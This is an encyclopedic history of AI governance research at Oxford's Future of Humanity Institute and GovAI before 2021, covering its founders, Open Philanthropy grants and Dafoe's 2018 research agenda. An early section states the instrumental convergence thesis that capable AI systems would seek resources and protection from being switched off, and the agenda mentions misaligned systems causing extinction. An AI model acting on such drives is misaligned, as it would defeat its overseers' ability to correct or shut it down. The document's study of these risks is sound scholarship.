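# AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before 2021

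## The institute, its AI governance group and the question they studied

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it, bringing together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on large questions about the human future. From 2016, a small group connected with FHI tried to establish artificial intelligence (AI) governance as a research subject. The term covers the norms, policies, institutions and laws by which people decide how to build and use AI, and the study of them. The group changed its name more than once and is best known as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and FHI closed in April 2024.

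### From existential risk to AI, and from AI to politics

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI from its early years, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete, but it is detailed, and other documents confirm many of its dates.

By that account, FHI took up AI slowly. It began with Bostrom, three salaried researchers and a European project on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Its members also worked on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks covered AI as one topic among several.

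In 2009 Bostrom started to write a book about existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first on AI. Participants received an early manuscript of the AI book, and Demis Hassabis gave a talk for DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired two technical researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and it became a bestseller.

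In these years FHI's researchers developed two theses about very capable machines. The orthogonality thesis is that a system could pursue almost any goal intelligently, so high intelligence does not bring good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. If both are right, a very capable system is likely to be dangerous unless its designers take care to make it safe. The obvious response is technical research on how to do that.

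But a method for building safe systems helps only if developers use it. A company that fears a rival can save months by skipping it, and a government that fears another government can press its companies to do the same. In *AI Governance*, the group's research agenda, Dafoe (2018) gave this as a reason to expect more danger from AI when laboratories or countries race each other, because safety work probably takes time and money. Sandberg similarly explains that FHI turned to governance because even a complete technical solution might not be enough, since getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems.

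FHI was considering political questions about AI before 2017, when, by Sandberg's account, governance joined its earlier work on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a mathematical model of a race between AI developers in 2013. *Superintelligence*, published the next year, has chapters on strategy that Dafoe later recommended to newcomers as an overview of the governance field. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes Bostrom's proposal for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop AI policies for governments and industry. Around 2017 FHI gained a political scientist to lead its governance work and a team to do it.

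That political scientist was Allan Dafoe. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), he said that interest in the politics of AI had followed interest in AI safety by about two years. He explained that AI researchers noticed the safety problem first and could start on it at once, while social scientists and policy makers were further from the technology. He credited much of the growing attention to *Superintelligence* and to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

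### Names, dates and size

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale when he and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* records the founding. GovAI says the group was based at Yale and was succeeded at Oxford by the Governance of AI Program in 2017 and the Center for the Governance of AI in 2018. The move to Oxford was gradual. Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that became GovAI's largest funder, supported Dafoe's research in 2017 while he was still at Yale and made a further grant for the work he led at Oxford.

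The research agenda's title page dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0, the text that most readers know, to 27 August 2018. The new name was in use by 18 May 2018, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview, though for some time it was spelled with both "Center" and "Centre".

Because of these name changes, GovAI's founding can be dated to three different years. GovAI's website gives 2018, while Sandberg begins with the 2017 program. Ben Garfinkel, now the executive director, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the organisation had started ten years before, which fits only the Yale-based group of 2016. The earliest date is the most useful for a history of the research, because Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had already released a joint working paper on policy for superintelligent machines by December 2016.

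The group stayed small. These are the figures it gave in its annual reports:

| Annual report | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Output listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | 5, all full-time | a network, without a number | more than 10 research outputs |
| GovAI, 2019 | 7 | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 op-eds |
| GovAI, 2020 | 9 | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 5 op-eds or blog posts |

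It is hard to say exactly who belonged to the group. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe said almost a dozen people were working on governance, while that year's report listed five full-time researchers; he may have been counting part-time staff and affiliates. GovAI's publication lists also included work done largely by outsiders. Its list for 2020 included a report on how to verify AI developers' claims, which was led by researchers at the company OpenAI. Three of the report's 59 authors were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. Still, GovAI became the largest team at FHI, according to Sandberg, and the institute had around 40 staff at its peak.

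### The people

Before he turned to AI, Dafoe had studied why war has declined, how reputation and honour push leaders towards it, and how provocation makes a crisis worse. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and, as Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's history, first came to FHI as a volunteer doing the lowest-level office tasks. Miles Brundage was at FHI while he worked on a doctorate at Arizona State University. In his dissertation, Brundage (2019) connected AI to responsible research and innovation, an approach in science policy that asks researchers to weigh the social effects of their work as they do it. In 2016 he was also building a game-theoretic model of openness in AI, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do.

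Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung arrived as project managers in 2018 and together filled one and a half full-time posts. Leung was also a researcher, and in 2019 she finished an Oxford doctorate on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Anderljung signed as head of operations and policy engagement in the *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*.

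Garfinkel wrote about cryptography, AI's effects on conflict, and whether the standard arguments about AI risk are sound. He became a doctoral scholar with the group in 2019. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI policy and published translations of Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Baobao Zhang worked on opinion surveys of AI researchers and of the American public.

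Many of GovAI's staff and funders came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up FHI's ideas about existential risk, and they in turn influenced FHI to choose topics where its own work would make the largest difference. Dafoe similarly advised researchers in the agenda to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected. He said he was writing for people who prioritize extreme stakes, including effective altruists, but that his focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean he thought them likely, or more important than all others.

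### What they meant by the question

AI safety and AI governance have the same aim, but Dafoe separated them by subject matter. Safety research deals with the technical side of building AI, while governance research deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it, including their incentives, training, available time and employer. For example, safety researchers might study whether a training method makes a system follow its operators' instructions. Governance researchers might study whether a company under pressure will pay for that method, and whether a regulator could tell if it had.

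AI governance and AI safety overlap when rival states want to agree to build only safe systems. Each side needs a way to check on the other, which depends on whether outsiders can tell from a system's properties that it is safe. Dafoe therefore included AI safety among the subjects that governance researchers had to understand.

Dafoe also wrote that good institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the gravest risks, and that without them perhaps only a technical miracle would work. Sandberg later made the much weaker claim that technical success might not be enough, which requires only that institutions matter. Dafoe's claim also requires that good institutions would ensure the technical problem is solved, and that depends on how hard the problem is.

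The group's central term was transformative AI, which usually means AI whose effects would equal or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. GovAI's description of itself in early 2019, *About us*, gives a similar definition, with the industrial revolution as the comparison. Dafoe credited this strong sense to Open Philanthropy but used a weaker one in the agenda, where transformative AI is advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". The wider definition let the group join the general debate about AI's effects, most of which concerned smaller changes. It would also keep researchers alert to modest beginnings, since few people would have seen a revolution in the first steam engines. Dafoe acknowledged that it might also draw attention away from the largest effects. A claim about transformative AI from these years can therefore refer to a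 new industrial revolution or to something much smaller, and whether it has come true can depend on which definition it used.

Dafoe and his colleagues also described AI as a general purpose technology, one that changes many parts of economic, military and social life. GovAI gave railways, electricity and the internet as earlier examples. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe used the idea to explain why AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. Nuclear power was useful, but no economy depended on it as he expected every sector to depend on AI, so the incentive to push ahead with AI was far stronger. The danger was also harder to isolate. After the Second World War, American planners could identify steps in the nuclear cycle that a country had little reason to carry out unless it wanted a bomb, and propose to control the sites where they took place. But an AI system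 built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one with little change.

### Evidence about something that did not yet exist

When the group started, transformative AI did not exist, so nobody could observe how governments and companies behave around it. The best systems of the time were "more or less toys", as Garfinkel put it in GovAI's report for 2025. The researchers had to study their subject indirectly, through international security, the history of technology, law and public opinion. Dafoe made this variety a policy, arguing in 2020 that the group should collect many kinds of expertise because it was highly uncertain about the technical and geopolitical shape of the problem. The results are easier to judge by method than by date or author, because each method supports a different sort of claim.

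A formal model starts from assumptions about what developers or states want and know, and derives what they would then do. The derivation can be exact, but its result, such as how much risk the actors will take, applies only to the kind of actors and situation the model assumes. Only other evidence can show whether real companies resemble those actors.

Survey results depend on how the questions were worded and when they were asked. If the sampling is sound, the answers of 2,000 Americans show American opinion at the time. When AI researchers are asked when machines will outperform people, their answers show what researchers believe, which is weaker evidence about when it will happen. Dafoe wrote that the forecasts in one such survey, which he co-authored, were not especially reliable because the respondents were not experts at forecasting and nobody knew whether they were calibrated (whether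 the things they call 25 per cent likely happen about a quarter of the time).

Historical cases show that something can happen and how it came about, but there are few of them and each has its peculiarities. The group closely studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure, and he told Wiblin and Harris that the episode was not a clean test of whether binding international control can work. He cautioned elsewhere that such cases might be "of limited transferability" to AI, which involves different countries, private companies and broader interests.

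Conceptual arguments and proposals for new rules need different tests. A conceptual argument can show that a familiar list of risks omits one, but not how likely that risk is. A well-designed proposal can still fail because no one is willing to adopt it, and evidence about adoption comes only after publication.

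## Grant records: what Open Philanthropy paid for and why

Open Philanthropy published a short web page for each of its grants, giving the amount, the purpose and sometimes the reasons. Between 2016 and 2020 it granted about $18 million to FHI and to Dafoe's research, but set aside only a small part of that specifically for AI governance. The pages are good evidence of amounts and stated aims, but weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's doubts, because the grantees' staff usually reviewed the text before publication.

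### From one biosecurity post to £13.4 million

The first grant, made in 2016, was unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records that FHI received £88,922 ($115,652) to hire Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy regarded this grant as part of a larger one, which followed in March 2017.

The larger grant was £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), reserves mattered because FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that were large, irregular and hard to predict. With a year's spending in reserve, it could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application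 had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants. In its own announcement, FHI listed "AI strategy" as one of four research themes that the money would support, along with AI safety, biosecurity and macrostrategy, its term for the study of what matters most to humanity's long-term future.

Open Philanthropy also funded Dafoe's research separately. In 2017 it made two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's stay in Oxford. It gave Oxford a further £323,646 ($429,770) for the work he led at FHI.

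Open Philanthropy made its largest awards to FHI in July 2018, offering up to £13,428,434 over three years, or about £4.5 million a year. Part of the money was conditional on successful hiring, and Open Philanthropy recorded $12,250,810 as committed. If FHI had received the maximum and kept its other income of about £1 million, its annual budget would have grown more than fivefold.

GovAI's 2018 report gives a different figure, £13.3 million, probably because Open Philanthropy later amended the grant. Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that ran Open Philanthropy until 2017, kept an older version of the grant description, with amendments up to September 2019. That version gives a ceiling of £13,328,434, which rounds to GovAI's figure. Open Philanthropy amended the grant again in December 2020 and January 2021, and its own page shows a ceiling exactly £100,000 higher.

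More importantly, GovAI described the £13.3 million as money FHI had been awarded, when it was a maximum. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* announced a donation of "up to" that amount, with £6 million committed at the start. Open Philanthropy recorded later commitments only in dollars. At the exchange rates it used for its other FHI grants, $12,250,810 is between £9.2 million and £10 million, roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the maximum.

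Sandberg reports that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. He does not say whether he is counting money that Open Philanthropy never committed. FHI's actual income from the grant was therefore lower than the £4.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy hoped to give.

Open Philanthropy then made two grants to train researchers in 2020. In February it gave $939,263 for new doctoral places at FHI. In May it gave £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) for the Research Scholars Programme, which paid early-career researchers to spend two years at the institute.

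In the same month GovAI received a grant in its own name, $450,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy. The money came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university research groups. GovAI intended to use it to bring two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher to Oxford. In its report for that year, GovAI welcomed two visiting senior researchers, the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager.

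### The share that went to AI governance

The table lists the grants in dollars.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FHI | Biosecurity post | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | FHI | General support | $1,995,425 |
| 2017 | Yale | Dafoe's research on AI politics | $299,320 |
| Undated | Oxford | Dafoe's research on AI politics | $429,770 |
| July 2018 | FHI | AI risk, biosecurity, macrostrategy, training | $12,250,810 |
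| February 2020 | FHI | Doctoral places | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | FHI | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| May 2020 | GovAI | General support | $450,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$18,066,464** |

The two entries for Dafoe's research and the grant to GovAI add up to about $1.18 million, or 6.5 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy intended more than this for AI governance. It says its earlier support for FHI had helped pay for part of the Governance of AI Program, and it named that program among the largest parts of the 2018 package.

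The grant records don't show how much of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI governance research at FHI. The 2018 money also paid for biosecurity, macrostrategy and the Research Scholars Programme, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown. The training grants are just as hard to divide, since a doctoral student or research scholar could work on any of FHI's subjects. Even if Open Philanthropy had published a planned division, hiring difficulties could have changed what each group received.

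Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years, through the Centre for Effective Altruism, to do research and train newcomers to the field. That is about $1.27 million a year, more than all the earmarked support up to 2020. The grant gives some idea of what the group cost once it had to cover its own expenses, but it is only a rough guide to the Oxford years, when GovAI was smaller and shared FHI's offices and administrators.

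### The case for the money, and the funder's doubts

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning most fully in 2017, for a grant about one-sixth the size of the total it committed under the 2018 awards. It described the purposes of the 2018 awards but did not argue for them. For the 2020 grants, it referred readers to its earlier explanations and said that a committee's combined judgments had set the amounts.

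Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis yet of the risks from advanced AI, and he hoped more money would help Bostrom produce more. He was impressed by the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's researchers. He also saw their alignment with effective altruist values and their technical work with DeepMind as strengths. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and track record on strategic questions about AI risk.

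Open Philanthropy put more emphasis on recruitment in its later writing. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* names GovAI among the funder's "broad field-building activities", which were meant to find and support capable people who wanted transformative AI to bring lasting benefits. On this view, a grant could succeed by starting careers even if it produced few important papers.

Open Philanthropy also listed four reservations on the 2017 page, one of which was that FHI depended heavily on Bostrom. It believed that he was responsible for much of FHI's most influential work, that his own research already had funding, and that he gave junior staff little guidance. Additional money might therefore achieve much less than the earlier money had. In AI governance, at least, other people soon produced most of the group's output. In GovAI's annual lists of research, Bostrom is named as an author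 of two of the ten works in 2018, one of eleven in 2019 and one of seventeen in 2020.

A related worry was that junior researchers got little attention from a senior academic and might therefore choose or carry out projects less well. Dafoe's appointment gave the governance researchers a senior academic. He is named as an author on four of the ten works listed for 2018, six of the eleven for 2019 and thirteen of the seventeen for 2020. These counts do not measure how well he supervised anyone, but they suggest that he was closely involved and that GovAI had come to depend on him much as FHI had depended on Bostrom.

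Open Philanthropy thought that FHI's knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, and that this could damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points. GovAI largely dealt with this by working with technical researchers elsewhere. For example, GovAI lists eight authors for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 report on building AI systems that can cooperate, six of whom worked at DeepMind. This is good evidence that GovAI had access to technical expertise, but weaker evidence that it had such expertise itself. Getting that expertise from a leading AI company could also make GovAI dependent on the company.

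The remaining doubt was about FHI's limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy. According to GovAI, the group took on Hiski Haukkala as a policy expert and Ulrike Franke and Brian Tse as policy affiliates in 2019. These appointments are relevant to that doubt, but they don't show whether the group became good at policy work, which depends on its dealings with governments.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 reservations did not include the problem Sandberg blames most for FHI's decline, its relationship with its own university. He says one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising funds or hiring. Sandberg tells the story from FHI's side, though he admits the institute put too little effort into university politics and failed to reorganise itself properly as it grew.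 If he is broadly right, Open Philanthropy correctly expected extra money to have diminishing effects but missed one of the main reasons. It did limit how much money could go unused by making part of the 2018 award conditional on hiring.

### The other funders

GovAI had other sources of money, all of them apparently much smaller. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave $276,000. Its description of the grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), sets out four subjects for research:

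- AI research and policy thinking in China
- relations between governments and AI companies
- ways to verify agreements about the development and use of AI
- properties of AI systems that might affect how states choose to govern them

GovAI and Baobao Zhang worked together on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Even if all of that grant is counted as GovAI's, Open Philanthropy provided $1.18 million of the $1.71 million that can be traced specifically to AI governance, or nearly 70 per cent. Including any part of the general grants to FHI would raise that share.

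GovAI thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, in 2018 and the European Research Council in 2020, but did not say how much either had contributed to its work. The European Research Council had given FHI €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. FHI researchers had also received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, before GovAI existed. FHI could therefore win money from funders other than Open Philanthropy, but these grants cannot simply be added to GovAI's income.

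### The funder's influence on the research

A research group that relies on one funder may avoid conclusions that the funder would dislike. Open Philanthropy also had its own views on GovAI's subject, and the two organisations shared ideas. Dafoe credited Open Philanthropy with the strong definition of transformative AI in his research agenda. In 2019 GovAI reported that Garfinkel had written internal documents on arguments about AI risk, "many of which are shared with OPP" (the Open Philanthropy Project), so the funder could read work that other researchers could not check.

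Garfinkel examined the kind of argument that had persuaded many people to fund work on AI risk. On a 2020 podcast that GovAI included in its annual report, he argued that the classic case for expecting catastrophic accidents from AI often relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on simple thought experiments. He was not sure that these amounted to strong evidence. Open Philanthropy continued to fund GovAI, and Garfinkel later became its director. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder required agreement on the dangers of AI.

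But this is a limited test of independence. Garfinkel still thought work on AI governance and safety was very valuable, so his criticism did not undermine the case for GovAI's existence. It is unknown how Open Philanthropy would have responded if its grantees had concluded that the field deserved much less money.

The form of the grants also gave researchers some freedom. Sandberg says that generous, unrestricted funding let FHI expand in whatever directions it thought would make the most difference, and that staff could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. Earlier funding had come with more conditions. The reinsurance company Amlin had paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study risks in the insurance business, which Sandberg thought was not a natural fit for the institute.

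Sandberg adds, though, that the foundation was "aligned with FHI's mission", which suggests that Open Philanthropy more likely influenced the research by choosing people who already shared its priorities than by telling them what to conclude. It had counted alignment with effective altruism as one of FHI's strengths, and the Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided the size of its 2020 grants. A political scientist who thought that extreme risks from AI were a distraction would have had little reason to apply to GovAI, which would have had little reason to appoint them. The Future of Life Institute had similar concerns, so its money did little to widen the range of views among GovAI's funders. Critics have since complained about effective altruism's influence on the whole field.

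The public record supports the claim that Open Philanthropy favoured certain questions, and the people who cared about them, when choosing what to fund. It contains no case of Open Philanthropy changing or suppressing a result, though such a case would most likely appear in private correspondence.

### GovAI without the grants

It is even harder to say what would have happened without Open Philanthropy's grants. The research had begun before the large grants arrived, with the Yale group of 2016 and its joint paper with Bostrom. FHI also had other funders, some of which might have paid for governance research if Open Philanthropy had not. General support complicates the question further, because a grant spent on one project frees other money for the next. For example, a post that Open Philanthropy appeared to fund might have existed anyway, with the grant in effect funding a different post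 that no grant page mentions.

Other evidence also suggests that the money mattered a great deal. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant description, there had been very little academic work on the design of institutions for advanced AI, so a researcher in the subject had few other places to work. Sandberg recalls that when money was short in its early years, FHI sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay its bills. Without Open Philanthropy, the group would most plausibly have been smaller and spent more of its time on subjects academic funders already recognised, though this is an inference from FHI's earlier history. In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed questions about what FHI's new staff would produce and whether the reserves would prove useful, but its short account of the 2018 awards did not report the answers.

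## Conceptual work: the 2018 research agenda and the arguments behind it

Dafoe completed version 1.0 of the group's research agenda in August 2018, a month after Open Philanthropy made its largest awards to FHI. In its 53 pages, he lists questions, points to existing reading and explains why the answers could matter, but reports almost no findings. He and his colleagues gave more of the reasoning in an article on kinds of risk, an essay on how research affects decisions and two philosophical papers.

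### The opening scenario and four catastrophes

Dafoe begins with a scenario he calls hypothetical but not implausible. A year from now, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman capabilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. These might include lie detection, cyber-operations, persuasion, military intelligence, science and perhaps AI research itself. The staff know that breakthroughs are likely, but not which will come first, how they will work or how hard they will be to make safe. Dafoe defines the governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

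He wanted research to start early because governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up a competent regulator. If they began when the laboratory in the scenario made its discovery, they would probably finish too late.

Dafoe then names four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to remove. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their fellow citizens, but a ruler with obedient machines would not need their consent. AI could also lead to war between great powers, either because one sees an advantage in attacking first or a crisis escalates faster than people can manage. A broadly superhuman system whose goals do not match human values could cause human extinction. Even if people avoided all of this, companies and states could gradually sacrifice what people care about to keep pace with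 rivals.

Only the danger from misaligned systems requires AI that is better than people at almost everything. Dafoe went further in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, arguing that extreme risks could arise even if algorithms and chips stopped improving. With more data and sensors, existing methods might displace workers on a large scale, entrench a few giant companies, help governments control their citizens or reveal the positions of nuclear missile submarines. His case for governance research therefore depended less on forecasts of superintelligence than the scenario suggests.

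The agenda concentrated on extreme risks, although Dafoe did not claim that they were likely. He gave three reasons for emphasising risks over opportunities: people often need to anticipate risks sooner, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people dislike losses more than they value equal gains.

In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe used the history of war to explain the focus on extremes. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so a researcher who wanted to reduce deaths would study wars like those. He then extended the argument to human extinction. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives, and reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save 1,000 of them on average.

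Dafoe told his audience not to take the numbers too seriously. They measure only what is at stake, while a decision about research also depends on whether the research can change the outcome. By these figures, even a tiny reduction in risk would be very valuable, but nobody can measure whether a paper on AI politics has reduced the risk that much or slightly increased it.

Dafoe called the agenda long, dense and incomplete, and said it covered subjects outside his expertise. He chose not to tell readers which problem to work on first, because he thought the research community should cover a wide range of problems and individuals should specialise according to their skills and interests.

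### Three groups of questions

Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compared them to building a city. Builders need to know the strength and price of steel. They also have to deal with developers, residents and businesses that want different things, and they need a plan that most of them could accept.

An early question about the technical landscape is whether transformative capabilities will arrive one by one or nearly all at once. If they arrive together, research on their likely order will be of little use. Dafoe listed several ways in which progress could be sudden and illustrated two of them with a simple formula. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs and is only as high as the lowest of them:

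f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, X is the bottleneck, because raising it to 1 immediately raises progress from 0 to 1. If X and Y are 0 while Z is 1, Z is an "overhang", a useful resource that has no effect until the other inputs improve. His examples of possible overhangs included spare computing power and the text of the internet.

The formula shows only how a jump could happen. Dafoe cited sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and noted that technology usually advances gradually and unevenly, in many places at once.

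He also asked how much safety would cost. If developers could prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of building a system, ordinary incentives might be enough. At 10 to 100 per cent, the result would depend on whether companies had reason to pay, perhaps because earlier accidents had led to lawsuits and regulation. Safety might also cost more than the system itself, a possibility he compared to landing on the Moon without a single test launch. The higher the cost, and the greater the reward for being slightly ahead of competitors, the more drastic the political solution would have to be.

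The questions about AI politics cover voters, companies, governments and armies. For example:

- Will surveillance, persuasion and robotics make totalitarian systems more capable and resilient?
- Under what circumstances would a state take control of AI research or restrict access to it?
- Is a race more dangerous when the leader's margin is small?

Researchers have tried to answer the last of these questions with formal models. Dafoe conjectured that states need a strong shared interest in an agreement, some trust, and a common idea of what compliance means if they are to cooperate to avoid or end a race. He thought it would also help if they could check compliance quickly and openly, if being cheated would not be disastrous, and if cheating brought little gain.

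He thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four of these conditions. But states might come to see an uncontrolled race as a threat to everyone's existence, and he described relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

Dafoe also described four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would check compliance and authorise states to punish violations, as the World Trade Organization does with trade rules. A third, stronger still, would have the means to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, as American planners had proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. Dafoe thought the standard-setting body was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.

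In the part on ideal governance, he asked what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He also asked what values different publics and elites share, what the least intrusive arrangements are that could prevent a catastrophe, and how a powerful institution could resist both capture by a dictator and tyranny by a majority. He acknowledged that this was the least developed part of the agenda, and recommended learning from political scientists who already study constitutions instead of starting again.

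*Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review, instead organises the field by stage of research, from analysing problems to mapping possible responses and arguing for particular policies. This makes it easier to see whether research on a problem has led to a usable proposal. Dafoe's scheme shows more clearly which academic disciplines a problem needs, which was more useful to a group that was still recruiting.

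### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2018 Dafoe noted that discussions of AI safety concentrated on accidents and neglected dangers that emerge when many actors compete and cooperate. He developed the point with Remco Zwetsloot, a political science doctoral student at Yale and GovAI affiliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts were sorting risks into misuse and accidents, and so missing the role of incentives and power.

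A criminal who uses realistic fake audio to trick someone into revealing a password is misusing AI. A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits another vehicle has an accident. Structural risk arises when a technology changes circumstances so that even competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to do something dangerous.

Nuclear deterrence is their main example. A state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. If AI helps a rival analyse sensor data and locate the state's missile submarines, the state may fear losing its weapons and feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis. A nuclear war could follow even though every AI system worked as intended and none took part in the fighting.

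Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cited a prominent interpretation of the First World War, in which European railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war. As they acknowledged, historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

Structure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. An Uber test vehicle killed a person in early 2018, and observers at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing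 the self-driving unit. Different incentives, as well as better engineers, might have helped prevent the death.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested asking whether a danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. If so, punishing a culprit or training an engineer will not remove it, and the remedy has to change many people's behaviour together. For this reason, they wanted more historians and social scientists to work on AI. They cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that states can sometimes coordinate such a change.

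A common objection is that the categories overlap. Most disasters involve some mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, and the Uber crash fits under both accident and structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can answer that they proposed a "structural perspective" to complement the other two, not a third category for sorting events. But if the same event can belong to all three, nobody can add up the structural risks and compare the total with the totals for the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later explained the idea further, drawing largely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own work.

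Critics have also questioned the assumption that competition makes products less safe. A reader of a later essay by Dafoe pointed out that buyers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, so companies can compete on safety. The reader argued that the real problem with AI is that a dangerous system can harm people who neither built nor bought it. Dafoe replied that such harm makes the problem much worse but is not necessary for it. He argued that when two competitors are nearly level, a little extra effort can decide who wins, so both will put more into winning and less into everything else, including their own safety. His reply applies to the part of safety that does not help a company win, and the size of that part will differ between industries.

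### How research is supposed to affect decisions

In September 2020 Dafoe published *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay written mainly for people concerned with the very long-term future. He described how research can improve important decisions in two stages. Researchers first build up assets, such as technical solutions, knowledge, trusted advisers and a shared understanding of the risks. Later, when a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state faces an important decision, those assets help that person decide well.

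Dafoe contrasted two views of what research produces. On the "product model", a funder pays for the answer to a question, as when governments pay for a vaccine. On the "field-building model", the funder also gains people with relevant knowledge, professional reputations and contacts. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the research findings. He still thought most researchers should concentrate on doing good research, because that is how they gain the knowledge and the reputation.

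He illustrated the idea with the international control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the danger. But the negotiations in 1945 and 1946 depended on many things Wells could not have predicted, including Soviet espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the people involved. A detailed plan written decades earlier would have been almost useless. Experts who understood the subject and had the trust of leaders could still adapt what they knew to the situation.

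Dafoe thought uncertainty about the form advanced AI would take called for varied expertise. He described three ways to imagine it: as a single superintelligent agent, as an "ecology" of many different systems, or as a general purpose technology like electricity. He gave some weight to each. Anyone confident in the first picture should concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build such an agent. Under the other two, important decisions could be made in many places, and specialists in nuclear strategy, competition law or labour markets might all be needed.

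The portfolio argument is reasonable, but it does not determine how large each part should be. Dafoe admitted that prioritising becomes harder once most subjects deserve some attention. One reader asked whether this was really a single field, since planning for a secret superintelligence project seems to require different knowledge from protecting equality in an ordinary economy. Another replied that the two problems require some of the same expertise, such as the history of powerful technologies, and that researchers could split into subfields once they knew which problems were most pressing.

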